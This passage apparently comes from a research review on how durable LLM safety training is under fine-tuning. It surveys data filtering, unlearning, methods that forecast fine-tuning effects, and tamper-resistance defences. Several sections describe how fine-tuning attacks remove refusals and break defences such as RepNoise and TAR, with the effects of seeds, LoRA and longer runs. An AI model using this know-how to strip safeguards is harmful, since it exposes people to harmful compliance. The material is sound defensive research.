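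The 10,000-step attacks on the filtered models included two runs with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. Afterwards, these models still had less knowledge of biological threats than the unfiltered model had before it was attacked. Defences added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

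A model pretrained on filtered data has no suppressed mechanism for later training to revive, so an attacker has to teach it the missing knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found this difference between models trained without medical text and an unlearned model. Fine-tuning on the missing subject reduced the unlearned model's prediction error steeply almost at once, but reduced the filtered models' error gradually. In models of 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after filtering individual tokens from the pretraining data as it did after unlearning. After filtering whole documents, the method O'Brien and colleagues used, it took only 1.5 times as many as after unlearning.

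Filtering has limits that matter for any comparison with refusal. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. The models were also far from the state of the art, and O'Brien and colleagues measured their knowledge largely with multiple-choice questions.

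Filtering pretraining data doesn't seem to work for behaviour as it does for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as trying to comply with a harmful request. A model doesn't need specialist knowledge to comply. A developer could therefore use filtering to limit what a model can reveal once it stops refusing, but probably not to make refusal last.

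Even for knowledge, resistance to fine-tuning is modest in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single fine-tuning run like the one O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about $50 in computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Data may be the larger obstacle, since O'Brien and colleagues report that the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Maiwald and colleagues also found that fine-tuning specialised biology models could restore what filtering had removed for no more than about $80, though the cost rose with model size.

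It is also unclear how much of the measured resistance came from ignorance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that missing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow recovery, and they dispute that it explains O'Brien and colleagues' results.

### The cost of reversal

A forecast needs to estimate the reversal budget, as well as whether fine-tuning reuses or replaces the old mechanism. For a class F of later fine-tuning runs and a tolerance t, the reversal budget is the smallest budget at which any run in F raises harmful compliance above t. Safety training is durable up to a budget B if the reversal budget is greater than B, and fragile otherwise.

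How hard safety training is to undo depends on the easiest way to undo it. In the hypothetical medical model, destroying the estimate of a dose's effects might take 50,000 training steps and ruin the model, while teaching the model to ignore the estimate might take 50. Undoing the safety training would then take 50 steps, however well the forecaster understood the estimate. Reuse is still relevant, because a surviving old mechanism often provides an easy way to undo the training. But a forecaster would also have to consider ways around the new behaviour, how narrow the safety data were, and what the model learned before safety training.

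An attack may also weaken the model's other abilities. When Maiwald and colleagues restored what filtering had removed, their models became slightly worse at the tasks that filtering hadn't affected.

Researchers already judge pretraining defences by how hard they are to reverse. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses a subject during pretraining, measures success by how much fine-tuning a model needs to match one trained without suppression. It also adjusts the attacker's learning rate, since a badly chosen rate would make the defence look stronger than it is. But this method requires running the attack, so it is a measurement rather than a forecast.

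It is harder to predict from a model's internals how much fine-tuning it would take to undo safety training. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that, for unlearned models, the size of the change that training made to the weights is a poor guide on its own, although a large change might be expected to take longer to reverse. According to the paper, it matters more whether the change is concentrated in weights that the unwanted knowledge depends on.

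*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to forecasting how hard reversal would be. It studies language models that learned facts about fictional authors and then went through unlearning. For questions that a model no longer answers correctly, J-Access measures whether the missing name can still be read from its middle layers. Across 398 unlearned models, the typical score was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is the level before unlearning and 0 is the level of a model that never saw the facts.

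Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a sample of the models on facts about some of the authors and tested them on the others. Models with higher scores beforehand recovered in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70, but the score barely predicted which individual facts would return. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, so training on a few reopens it for the rest.

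This is encouraging because a measurement of a model's internals, taken before a training run, gives some information about how long reversal will take. But the score only ranks models, and a durability claim needs a predicted number of steps to compare with B. Among the models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, which are the ones a developer would be most likely to release, the score also correlated only weakly (0.18) with the amount of knowledge that returned. These results all concern lost facts, and a similar measure for refusal would have to detect how close a model is to complying with requests that it still refuses.

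A developer who trains models to score well on such a measure may not make reversal any harder. When Song and colleagues tried this with J-Access, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten facts that came back after fine-tuning rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the knowledge harder to detect with J-Access without making it harder to recover.

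## How accurately can the effects of fine-tuning be forecast today?

Some effects of fine-tuning are already quite predictable, but not the ones a durability claim depends on. The most accurate method predicts scores on ordinary tests without identifying a mechanism. Methods that use a model's internals can often rank training data by how much harm it will do, which would help a company screen its customers' data. The only method covered here that forecasts the rate of unsafe answers was about as accurate as assuming the rate would not change.

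### Simulating a run without training

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues imitate the effect of training by adding a summary of the data to the model's activations. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model over the training examples without changing its weights. At each layer, record the activations at the last token of every example and average them. Call this average h.
2. Ask the model test questions. At every layer, replace its activations a with a + αh, where the scaling factor α sets how strongly the data's average affects the answer.
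3. Count how many answers show the behaviour of interest. That share is the forecast.

The hope is that the average already contains a faint trace of what the model would learn from the data, and that adding the average makes this trace strong enough to detect.

Wang and colleagues tested this on data with hidden biases. Following earlier research, they used examples from a model told to love pandas, New York, Ronald Reagan or the UK, and removed any that seemed related to the subject. The panda examples were lists of numbers. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious, even when GPT-4o's prompt explained how such hidden signals work. The researchers also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on harmless instructions or on computer code. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B as percentages.

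| Behaviour and training data | Before | After | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours pandas, panda data | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Favours New York, New York data | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Favours Reagan, Reagan data | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| Favours the UK, UK data | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Unsafe answers, instructions on safety topics | 40.75 | 41.85 | 47.25 |
| Unsafe answers, instructions on other topics | 40.75 | 44.85 | 52.10 |
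| Unsafe answers, secure code | 40.75 | 47.85 | 45.05 |
| Unsafe answers, insecure code | 40.75 | 45.40 | 44.85 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The forecast rise for Reagan was about 13 points, but the actual rise was 89. The New York forecast was in the wrong direction and far off. Across the four biases, the average error was 40.5 points, compared with 46.0 for a forecast of no change.

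Wang and colleagues call the New York result an anomaly. Training on ordinary data with no hidden bias also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the hidden signal probably had little to do with the fall. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, during fine-tuning on data with no built-in preference, the more common a preference was at the start, the more it fluctuated, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. New York began with by far the highest rate of the four. Compared with ordinary data, the New York data may even have raised the preference slightly (3.4% versus 0.8%). But a developer needs to know where the model will end up, and that forecast was off by almost 80 points.

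On the safety results, which matter more here, the four forecasts missed by 5.40, 7.25, 2.80 and 0.55 points, an average of 4.0. A forecast of no change would have missed by 1.10, 4.10, 7.10 and 4.65 points, an average of 4.2. With only four datasets, that difference is negligible.

The forecasts were also poor at identifying which data would be more harmful. They were higher for both sets of instructions than for either set of code, but the code did more damage. Within each pair, the method ordered the sets correctly. None of the four runs raised the unsafe rate by much more than seven points, so this experiment can't show whether the method would have predicted a collapse like the one Guo and colleagues caused with 100 ordinary examples.

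### How the scaling factor was chosen

A forecaster must make every choice before seeing the outcome. Wang and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0 to 8 and say they "select the best result as our prediction". If "best" meant closest to what happened after training, the selected result would not be a forecast, because selecting it would require knowing the outcome.

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues describe a different rule, which is to use the largest factor at which the model still writes coherently and the hidden behaviour shows most strongly. The published figures fit this rule better. For the instructions on safety topics, a factor of 1 gave 43.25%, a factor of 2 gave 47.25%, and a factor of 3 wrecked the model's answers. They reported 47.25%, although 43.25% was closer to the true 41.85%. For the other instructions they reported 52.10%, although a factor of 1 would have given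 46.90%, closer to the true 44.85%.

Someone could apply that rule honestly before a run, but it can only forecast a rise or no change. The range includes a factor of 0, which leaves the model unchanged, so the highest result in the range can never be lower than the starting rate. This makes it less impressive that the forecast direction was right for seven of the eight datasets, and it means that no version of the New York forecast could have been right.

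The choice of factor also changes the error by more than the method improves on a forecast of no change. Using 1 instead of 2 would have cut the error from 5.40 points to 1.40 on one instruction set and from 7.25 to 2.05 on the other. Choosing the factor on one group of datasets and applying it unchanged to others would be a better test.

There is also some doubt about what the added average does. If it carried information about the effect of the data, subtracting it should push the behaviour the other way. This happened for Reagan, but for the instructions on safety topics, subtracting twice the average raised the unsafe rate to 48.00%, slightly more than adding it did. Adding a random vector lowered the rate to 35.68%, so not every disturbance raises it.

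The forecast also leaves out the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues got very different results from LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same number of Alpaca examples, but a forecast from the data alone would have to be the same for both. The amount of data hardly affects the forecast either. With a factor of 2, averaging 4 of the Reagan examples or 256 of them gave the same forecast, 17.6%.

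Forecasting was faster than fine-tuning. A forecast for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds on one processor, while the LoRA runs took 1,708 and 2,519 seconds. For Gemma-3-12b-it, the forecasts took about 700 seconds and the runs 5,643 and 7,371. Forecasting saved less than two hours in every case.

### Comparing training data with a known direction

*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a trait the developer cares about, such as malice or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The researchers have a model answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to display the trait and once with instructions to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers.

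To assess a dataset, they compare each training answer y with the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt x:

projection difference = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

Here, a is the average activation over an answer, and v is the persona vector scaled to length 1. Suppose the training answers average 5 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answers average 2. The difference is 3, which predicts that training will make the model more sycophantic. Subtracting the model's own average makes sense because training on flattering answers changes a model little if it already flatters.

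This comes closer to a mechanistic forecast than adding the average of the data does, because the score is available before training and refers to a particular direction. But the score is a distance in the model's activations, so a forecaster would need the scores and outcomes of finished runs to convert it into a rate of bad behaviour.

Bad traits may rise together, so a correlation between the score and later behaviour doesn't establish that the chosen direction is the one that matters. One way to check is to swap in another trait's direction. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) includes such a swap in its study of a defence that adds a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning. Adding the vector leaves the model less to learn along that direction. The "evil" vector protected models against both malicious and sycophantic training data, while the sycophancy vector protected only against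 sycophantic data. Gradients measured before training had the same asymmetry. The internal measurement therefore indicated the result in advance, but the "evil" vector clearly wasn't specific to its own trait.

Fine-tuning also moves activations in ways that have little to do with any trait. In an appendix, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned towards a different trait, one of which was refusing harmful requests. It measures how far each version's average activations shifted on 50 neutral prompts. About half the length of a typical shift lay along a single axis shared by all 24 versions. With that axis removed, traits that were opposites in behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in their activations than random pairs. Movement along a trait's direction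 may therefore reflect a general effect of fine-tuning. Movement backwards along a good trait's direction might not mean that the model is acquiring the opposite bad trait.

Very high correlations also deserve some suspicion, because a single large change can inflate them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.9993 between predicted and observed changes over successive intervals of training. Without the first interval, when the changes were largest, the correlation falls to 0.897, which is still high.

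### Ranking data by its danger to refusal

*DataShield* (2026) applies a similar idea to refusal. As Reddy and colleagues describe it, the method finds a compliance direction by comparing compliant answers with refusals, picks a layer that seems important for safety, and ranks training examples by how far they shift activations along that direction. The study then fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked examples and ran three tests of harmful compliance. It reports that the method could find both examples that damage safety and examples that are fairly safe to use.

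Xiao Wang and colleagues, in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, rank examples by their effect on the weights instead. They first make two reference directions by training one copy of a model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. For each new example, they calculate how one small training step on it would change the weights. The example's risk score is how well that change lines up with the harmful direction, minus how well it lines up with the safe one.

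To test the scores, Xiao Wang and colleagues divided each dataset into five groups of 1,000 examples, from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the rates of harmful compliance were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%, from the riskiest group to the safest. The rates fell at every step in 10 of 12 settings, which covered three models, two datasets and two versions of the harmful direction. With each of the five rival methods, they fell at every step in at most one of six settings.

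This is probably the best evidence so far that anyone can forecast the safety effects of ordinary data from a model's internals. Still, a reward model that only scores how safe the examples look did fairly well. It produced an average gap of 43.8 points between the riskiest and safest groups, compared with 49.9 for the method based on weights, but it was weak at ordering the groups in between.

Computing the scores also requires some earlier training runs, because the reference directions come from finished runs. The method works best when it starts from a model whose safety is already sensitive to small changes, which may mean a model saved partway through fine-tuning. With a less sensitive starting model, the rate for the group it ranked riskiest dropped from 71.3% to 38.4%, because the method was worse at finding the dangerous examples.

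Rankings carry over to new models better than rates do. Scores calculated on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also ranked the five groups correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. But the riskiest group led to harmful compliance of 55.1% in the 14-billion version and 28.9% in the 32-billion version. The order also held under full fine-tuning, where the riskiest group reached only 10.7%. A host could use such a ranking to decide which data to reject. For a durability claim, it would also need to know whether the rate will stay below its tolerance t, which the ranking doesn't show.

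A developer may not know in advance which direction to look at. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) work out from the dataset which concepts a model might learn. Their data consist of pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, and test statistically which features distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The results are hypotheses about what training will reinforce. Using this approach on Dolci, a popular open dataset, they found that training on it made a model easier to jailbreak. A developer could use such a warning to decide what to test for, but not to predict how large the effect will be.

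### When a first-order forecast is good enough

Many of these methods measure something at the start of training and assume that it will remain a good guide to the end. Mathematically, this is a first-order, or linear, approximation. If f is the model's output, θ₀ its starting weights and θ its weights after fine-tuning, then

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(θ₀) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the output changes as that weight moves. If the slopes stayed the same throughout training, a forecaster could work out much of what a run would do before it began. Treating them as constant is an excellent approximation for a small enough step, but it gets worse as the weights move further, at a rate that depends on how quickly the slopes change.

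Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, work out how to keep a run within the range where the approximation holds. They add a penalty to training that grows with the square of the distance from the starting weights, and its strength is λ. They prove that after training for time t,

distance moved ≤ 2LE · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

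E is the model's error on the new data before fine-tuning, and L is a limit on how steeply its outputs can change as the weights move. Without a penalty, the bound is 2LEt, which grows with training time t, while a penalty of strength λ makes it level off at 2LE/λ. If 2LE = 1 and t = 100, the bound is 100 without a penalty and about 10 with λ = 0.1.

They also bound the gap between the real model and its linear approximation. The slopes have to change smoothly within some radius r of the starting weights. If λ is at least 2LE/r, the weights can't leave that region during training, so a model that starts with large errors on the new data needs a stronger penalty. Even then, the bound grows with training time, so it is most useful for short runs.

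The experimental results were more mixed than the theorems. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. On a task of judging whether film reviews were positive, the weights moved 2.52 units with no penalty and 0.29 with the strongest. The gap between the real and linear models' outputs shrank much less, from 2.79 to 1.71, and was largest (3.40) with a weak penalty. The strongest penalty also lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%, but moderate penalties did not reduce it.

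The theory assumes a simpler kind of training than people use in practice, and the study measured task performance but not safety. Still, it suggests that a company that runs its customers' fine-tuning could require a penalty of this sort, which would make the results easier to forecast and might also preserve refusal.

The approximation fails when training changes what the model's internal units respond to, which researchers call *feature learning*. To see why, suppose an output is u × v, where u is the strength of a component that detects something and v is the strength of its connection to the output.

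If the detector already exists, u might be 1 and v might be 0.1. Fine-tuning raises v to 0.6, and the output goes from 0.1 to 0.6. The first-order forecast is exactly right because only v changes.

Now suppose fine-tuning has to build the detector as well. Both numbers start at 0.1 and rise to 1.1, so the output goes from 0.01 to 1.21. The slope for each number is the value of the other, which is 0.1 at the start. The first-order forecast is therefore 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.21, less than a fifth of the true result. It leaves out the product of the two changes, which accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2 increase.

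First-order forecasts should work best when fine-tuning reuses a mechanism and worst when it builds a replacement. It is hard to use them to tell which will happen, because a small predicted effect could mean either that the run will do little or that it will build a replacement whose parts hardly affect the output yet. Huang and colleagues' alignment theory has a similar limitation because it assumes nearly constant kernel ratios.

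The late collapse of safety that Xiao Wang and colleagues saw on Dolly is another problem for linear forecasts. They found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of Alpaca data. After training on 3,000 examples, Qwen3-8B's weights had moved about 8 units along the harmful direction and its safety score was 3.8. After 50,000 examples, the distance was about 12 and the score was −0.3, whereas a linear extrapolation from the smaller run would have predicted around 3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safety score declined more evenly on Alpaca.

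### Accurate forecasts without a mechanism

*TuneAhead*, by Luo and colleagues, shows how accurate a forecast can be without explaining the model's internals. For each proposed run, it calculates 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size and how many near-duplicates it contains. It then runs the first 100 steps of training and records 10 more measurements, including how steadily the error falls and how large the gradients are. A standard statistical model, trained on the results of past runs, predicts the test score from these 24 numbers.

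Luo and colleagues ran more than 1,300 LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and held back 370 to test the predictions. The root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points. Simply extrapolating from the first 100 steps gave an error of 7.43 points. The properties of the data and the trial run both contributed, since using either alone gave an error of about 3.4 or 3.5 points.

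The accuracy depends on training the predictor on many similar runs. Luo and colleagues built separate predictors for two other models, with 400 and 450 runs, and the errors rose to 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 for Qwen2-0.5B. They expect a substantially different model to need some runs of its own. All runs used LoRA within a modest range of settings.

TuneAhead can also indicate why it predicts that a run will fail. In one case it pointed to unstable early training and many duplicates in the data. After the researchers lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimiser and cleaned the data, the score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. These explanations are useful, but they concern the data and the course of training. They don't identify any part of the model that will change, so they give no particular reason to trust the prediction for a kind of run that wasn't in the predictor's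 training data.

A low average error can hide worse performance on rare cases. Luo and colleagues considered a company that uses the predictions to select only runs that would score above a threshold. With a threshold of 70%, only 2.9% of runs qualified. The predictor found 84% of those, but it selected 8.8% of all runs, so more than two-thirds of its selections fell short. Severe loss of safety might be similarly rare among a host's customers, so a forecaster with a low average error could still be unreliable about the few runs that matter most.

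Given enough finished runs, someone could train the same kind of predictor to predict rates of harmful compliance. Luo and colleagues haven't done so, and they warn against treating TuneAhead as a safety filter.

### How much a longer trial run helps

A companion paper looks at the limits of such predictions. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

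error after a trial of c steps ≈ irreducible part + K · c^(−a)

The irreducible part would remain even if the forecaster watched the whole run. It comes from noisy labels or an ambiguous test, for example. The second part is uncertainty about the rest of training, and it shrinks as the trial gets longer. *K* sets its size, and *a* sets how quickly it shrinks.

If K is 100 and a is 1, the second part is 1 after 100 steps. If a is 0.5, it is still 10 after 100 steps, and the trial would have to run for 10,000 steps to bring it down to 1. Luo, Wang and Tang prove a limit on how fast this uncertainty can fall, then use that limit to approximate how it does fall. The result applies once training has settled into a fairly regular pattern, and not to sudden changes early on.

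If each extra step adds a penalty of p, in the same units as the error, the formula also gives the best length for the trial, which is (aK/p)^(1/(a+1)) steps. With K at 100 and p at 0.01, that is 100 steps when a is 1 and about 290 when a is 0.5, so in this example the best trial is longer when uncertainty falls more slowly.

Luo, Wang and Tang sort fine-tuning tasks into three regimes:

- *Static-sufficient*: the data and the model largely settle the outcome, so a trial run adds little. Classifying the sentiment of reviews is an example.
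- *Dynamic-critical*: an accurate forecast is possible, but only after a fairly long trial, because the important changes come late. Maths word problems are an example.
- *Noise-dominant*: the irreducible part is so large that a longer trial hardly helps.

To estimate the quantities in the formula, the researchers repeated each task 1,500 times at every trial length. Trials of 25 steps assigned 69% of tasks to the same regime as the full analysis, and trials of 100 steps matched it for 90%.

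The tasks covered sentiment, maths, general knowledge, summarising and truthfulness. None of them measured refusal or harmful compliance, and nobody seems to have placed safety loss in any of the three regimes. The existing evidence doesn't settle which regime it belongs to. The late collapse of Qwen3-8B looks dynamic-critical, since there was little sign of it in the early steps. The damage that Guo and colleagues did with 100 examples came so early that a trial might not be much of a forecast. A 100-step trial on 100 examples goes through all of the data at least once, so it could remove the model's refusals by itself, and the developer would then be testing a model that had already been fine-tuned.

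### The methods side by side

None of the methods below both names the mechanism that a run will change and predicts the resulting rate of harmful compliance.

| Method | What it predicts | Fixed in advance? | Names a mechanism? | Tested on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the data's average activations (Wang and colleagues) | Rate of a bias or of unsafe answers | Doubtful, because of how the scaling factor was chosen | No | Yes, on four datasets |
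| Persona vectors (Runjin Chen and colleagues) | Shift towards a trait | Yes | Yes, a direction for the trait | On harmful traits, but not refusal |
| *DataShield* | Which examples will damage safety most | Yes | Partly: a compliance direction, but not how it will change | Yes |
| Risk scores from weight changes (Xiao Wang and colleagues) | Which examples will damage safety most | Yes, using directions from earlier runs | No, only a direction in the weights | Yes, in 12 settings |
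| Concepts in preference data (Bhalla and colleagues) | Which concepts training will reinforce | Yes, as hypotheses | Partly: features, but not how they will change | Yes, on jailbreaks |
| Linearised fine-tuning (Rahimi Afzal and colleagues) | Performance on a task | Yes | No | No |
| TuneAhead (Luo and colleagues) | Test scores | Yes, after a 100-step trial | No | No |

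## Can a forecast cover fine-tuning chosen to defeat it?

Researchers have tested their forecasts on fine-tuning runs they chose themselves, often with ordinary datasets and settings. Success on these runs is evidence that the forecasts will work on similar ones. But someone who downloads an open-weight model to remove its safeguards can choose a very different run, and nobody seems to have shown that a mechanistic forecast would be accurate for such a run.

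### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a forecaster predicts that none of 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the kind customers usually request will push harmful compliance above the tolerance t, and is right about 950 of them. A host about to train one more customer's model faces a 5% risk that it exceeds t, and can test the model afterwards. A hostile user who has the weights can keep trying runs until one exceeds t. Even if this user picks runs of the same kind at random, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 tries and 90% after 45. A user who knows something about how refusal fails will probably need fewer tries.

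Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, distinguish average-case safety, which is whether a typical user will remove the safeguards by accident, from worst-case security, which is whether any adversary can remove them on purpose. They add that a defence can make removal harder for adversaries on average without improving the worst case.

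The gap can be large for a single model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways, mostly by fine-tuning. For each pairing of model and method, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful version that lost no more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how fully and usefully it complies with a harmful request.

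Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after deliberate attacks, with a worst case of 0.88. A defence called CRL lowered the average after fine-tuning on harmless data to 0.26, but it made almost no difference against deliberate attacks, where the average was still 0.85 and the worst case was 0.87. All 21 models had a worst case above 0.74, and smaller tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters showed no sign that larger models are more resistant.

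### The hostile user moves last

A developer who publishes a model's weights finishes the safety training and makes any forecast before release. A hostile user can then study the model before choosing the data, method, settings and length of a fine-tuning run, and the developer can't respond. Extra training by the developer, a response considered in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), doesn't help much because the user picks a training budget after seeing the finished model.

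A good forecasting method could help a hostile user find a damaging fine-tuning run faster. If a developer can use it to screen thousands of possible runs with little compute, a user with the same weights can too, and can start with the run that looks most damaging. The developer's best response is to do the same search before release. Mistakes in the forecast would still favour the user, because the developer will have ignored any damaging run that the method wrongly rated as safe, and the user has to find only one.

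Qi and colleagues provide a small precedent for attacks guided by an understanding of mechanisms. They worked out why one defence resisted certain fine-tuning runs, then used that understanding to design a run that got past it. They recommend that testers choose attacks this way.

### Two defences and a change of seed

Defences against fine-tuning have a longer record than mechanistic forecasts, and they show what can happen to a guarantee based on a limited set of tests. Qi and colleagues re-examined two of them, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise trains a model to make its internal activations on harmful material resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and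 colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported resistance to fine-tuning runs of up to 5,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues reused the original studies' released models, code, data and settings. They changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them at random, and ran each attack five times. For RepNoise, at two of the three main learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as a run on the undefended model did.

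The re-test of TAR used four-option questions on knowledge related to biological weapons. The defended model initially scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The original study had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each of the three attacks exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

The originally reported figures fell within the range of the new results, so the first evaluations weren't wrong about the runs they measured. But results vary widely between runs, and those evaluations sampled them only once, while a hostile user can keep trying new runs.

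Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues switched to widely used training software. Fine-tuning a model protected by RepNoise on 100 harmless examples restored much of its harmful behaviour, so the defence could also fail by accident.

Averaging test results can hide the attacks that succeed. TAR's main results averaged over 28 "adversaries", 20 of which used the same basic attack on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's score at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, which looks like success, but anyone who wants the knowledge back can use one of the two attacks that work.

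Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best result other researchers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the difference is smaller than it looks. For example, at 32 examples per step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples.

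A defence can also work against the range of attacks it was tuned for and fail outside that range. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they had tuned this way scored at least 0.82.

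### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues asked what would happen if the attacker changed only the length of the run. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each protects against a limited kind of attacker. Some defences train a model to keep refusing when its weights or activations shift by a bounded amount. Others scramble its representation of harmful material, train it against a short simulated attack, or tie harmful behaviour to useful behaviour so that learning one damages the other. After release, nothing keeps an attacker within those limits. They cite a rule of thumb from research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

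They then applied six of the defences to four open models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In all 72, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

A rise in every run shows fairly little, since a model that starts near zero has almost no room to fall. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference by the end.

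Results varied more on the other models. The table gives four examples at the highest learning rate, with capability measured as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
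| VAA, Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

Zephyr defended with VAA is the clear exception, and its harmfulness also stayed at or below 0.069 at the other two learning rates. But it was less capable before any attack, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for undefended Zephyr.

Zloczower and colleagues used only one harmful dataset and one random seed per run. They varied how long the attacker trained but not how many different examples it had. Their longest run was three passes over the data, so the results don't show whether VAA would have protected Zephyr for longer.

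They say the defences erode because continued training moves a model out of the region where its defence works. This fits their results, but they measured harmfulness and capability, not when a model left such a region. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, at about the same stage as in the undefended model. Many of the defences may therefore have had only a small protected region, or none that mattered against this attack.

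### Does a forecast have a protected region too?

A forecast computed from the released weights is similarly local, because its measurements may no longer describe the model after a long fine-tuning run.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a mathematical account of how this could happen. They assume that safe behaviour depends on a few sensitive directions in the space of the model's weights. Moving a short way along one of these does a lot of damage, while moving in other directions does little. In simplified form, after training for a time T:

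movement along a sensitive direction ≈ aT + ½bT²

damage ≈ ½λ × (movement)²

Here, a measures how strongly training initially pushes the model along the sensitive direction, b measures how much the path bends towards that direction as training continues, and λ sets how much damage a given movement does. If a is zero, the first-order forecast is zero damage, but the actual damage is λb²T⁴/8, where T is the length of the run. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the damage by 16. A run that did 0.001 units of damage after 50 steps would do 0.016 after 100 and 0.256 after 200.

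This result covers only the early part of training, and it assumes a starting model that behaves exactly as its developer intended. Springer and colleagues also couldn't measure the bending in a real language model, because the calculation takes too much compute.

They did test a simpler score for how far a run had moved a model along its sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the riskier datasets from the safer ones, but under LoRA it showed no clear relationship with harm. They propose using the score to assess risk in advance, but they calculated it from the weight changes of finished runs, so they haven't yet shown that it works as a forecast.

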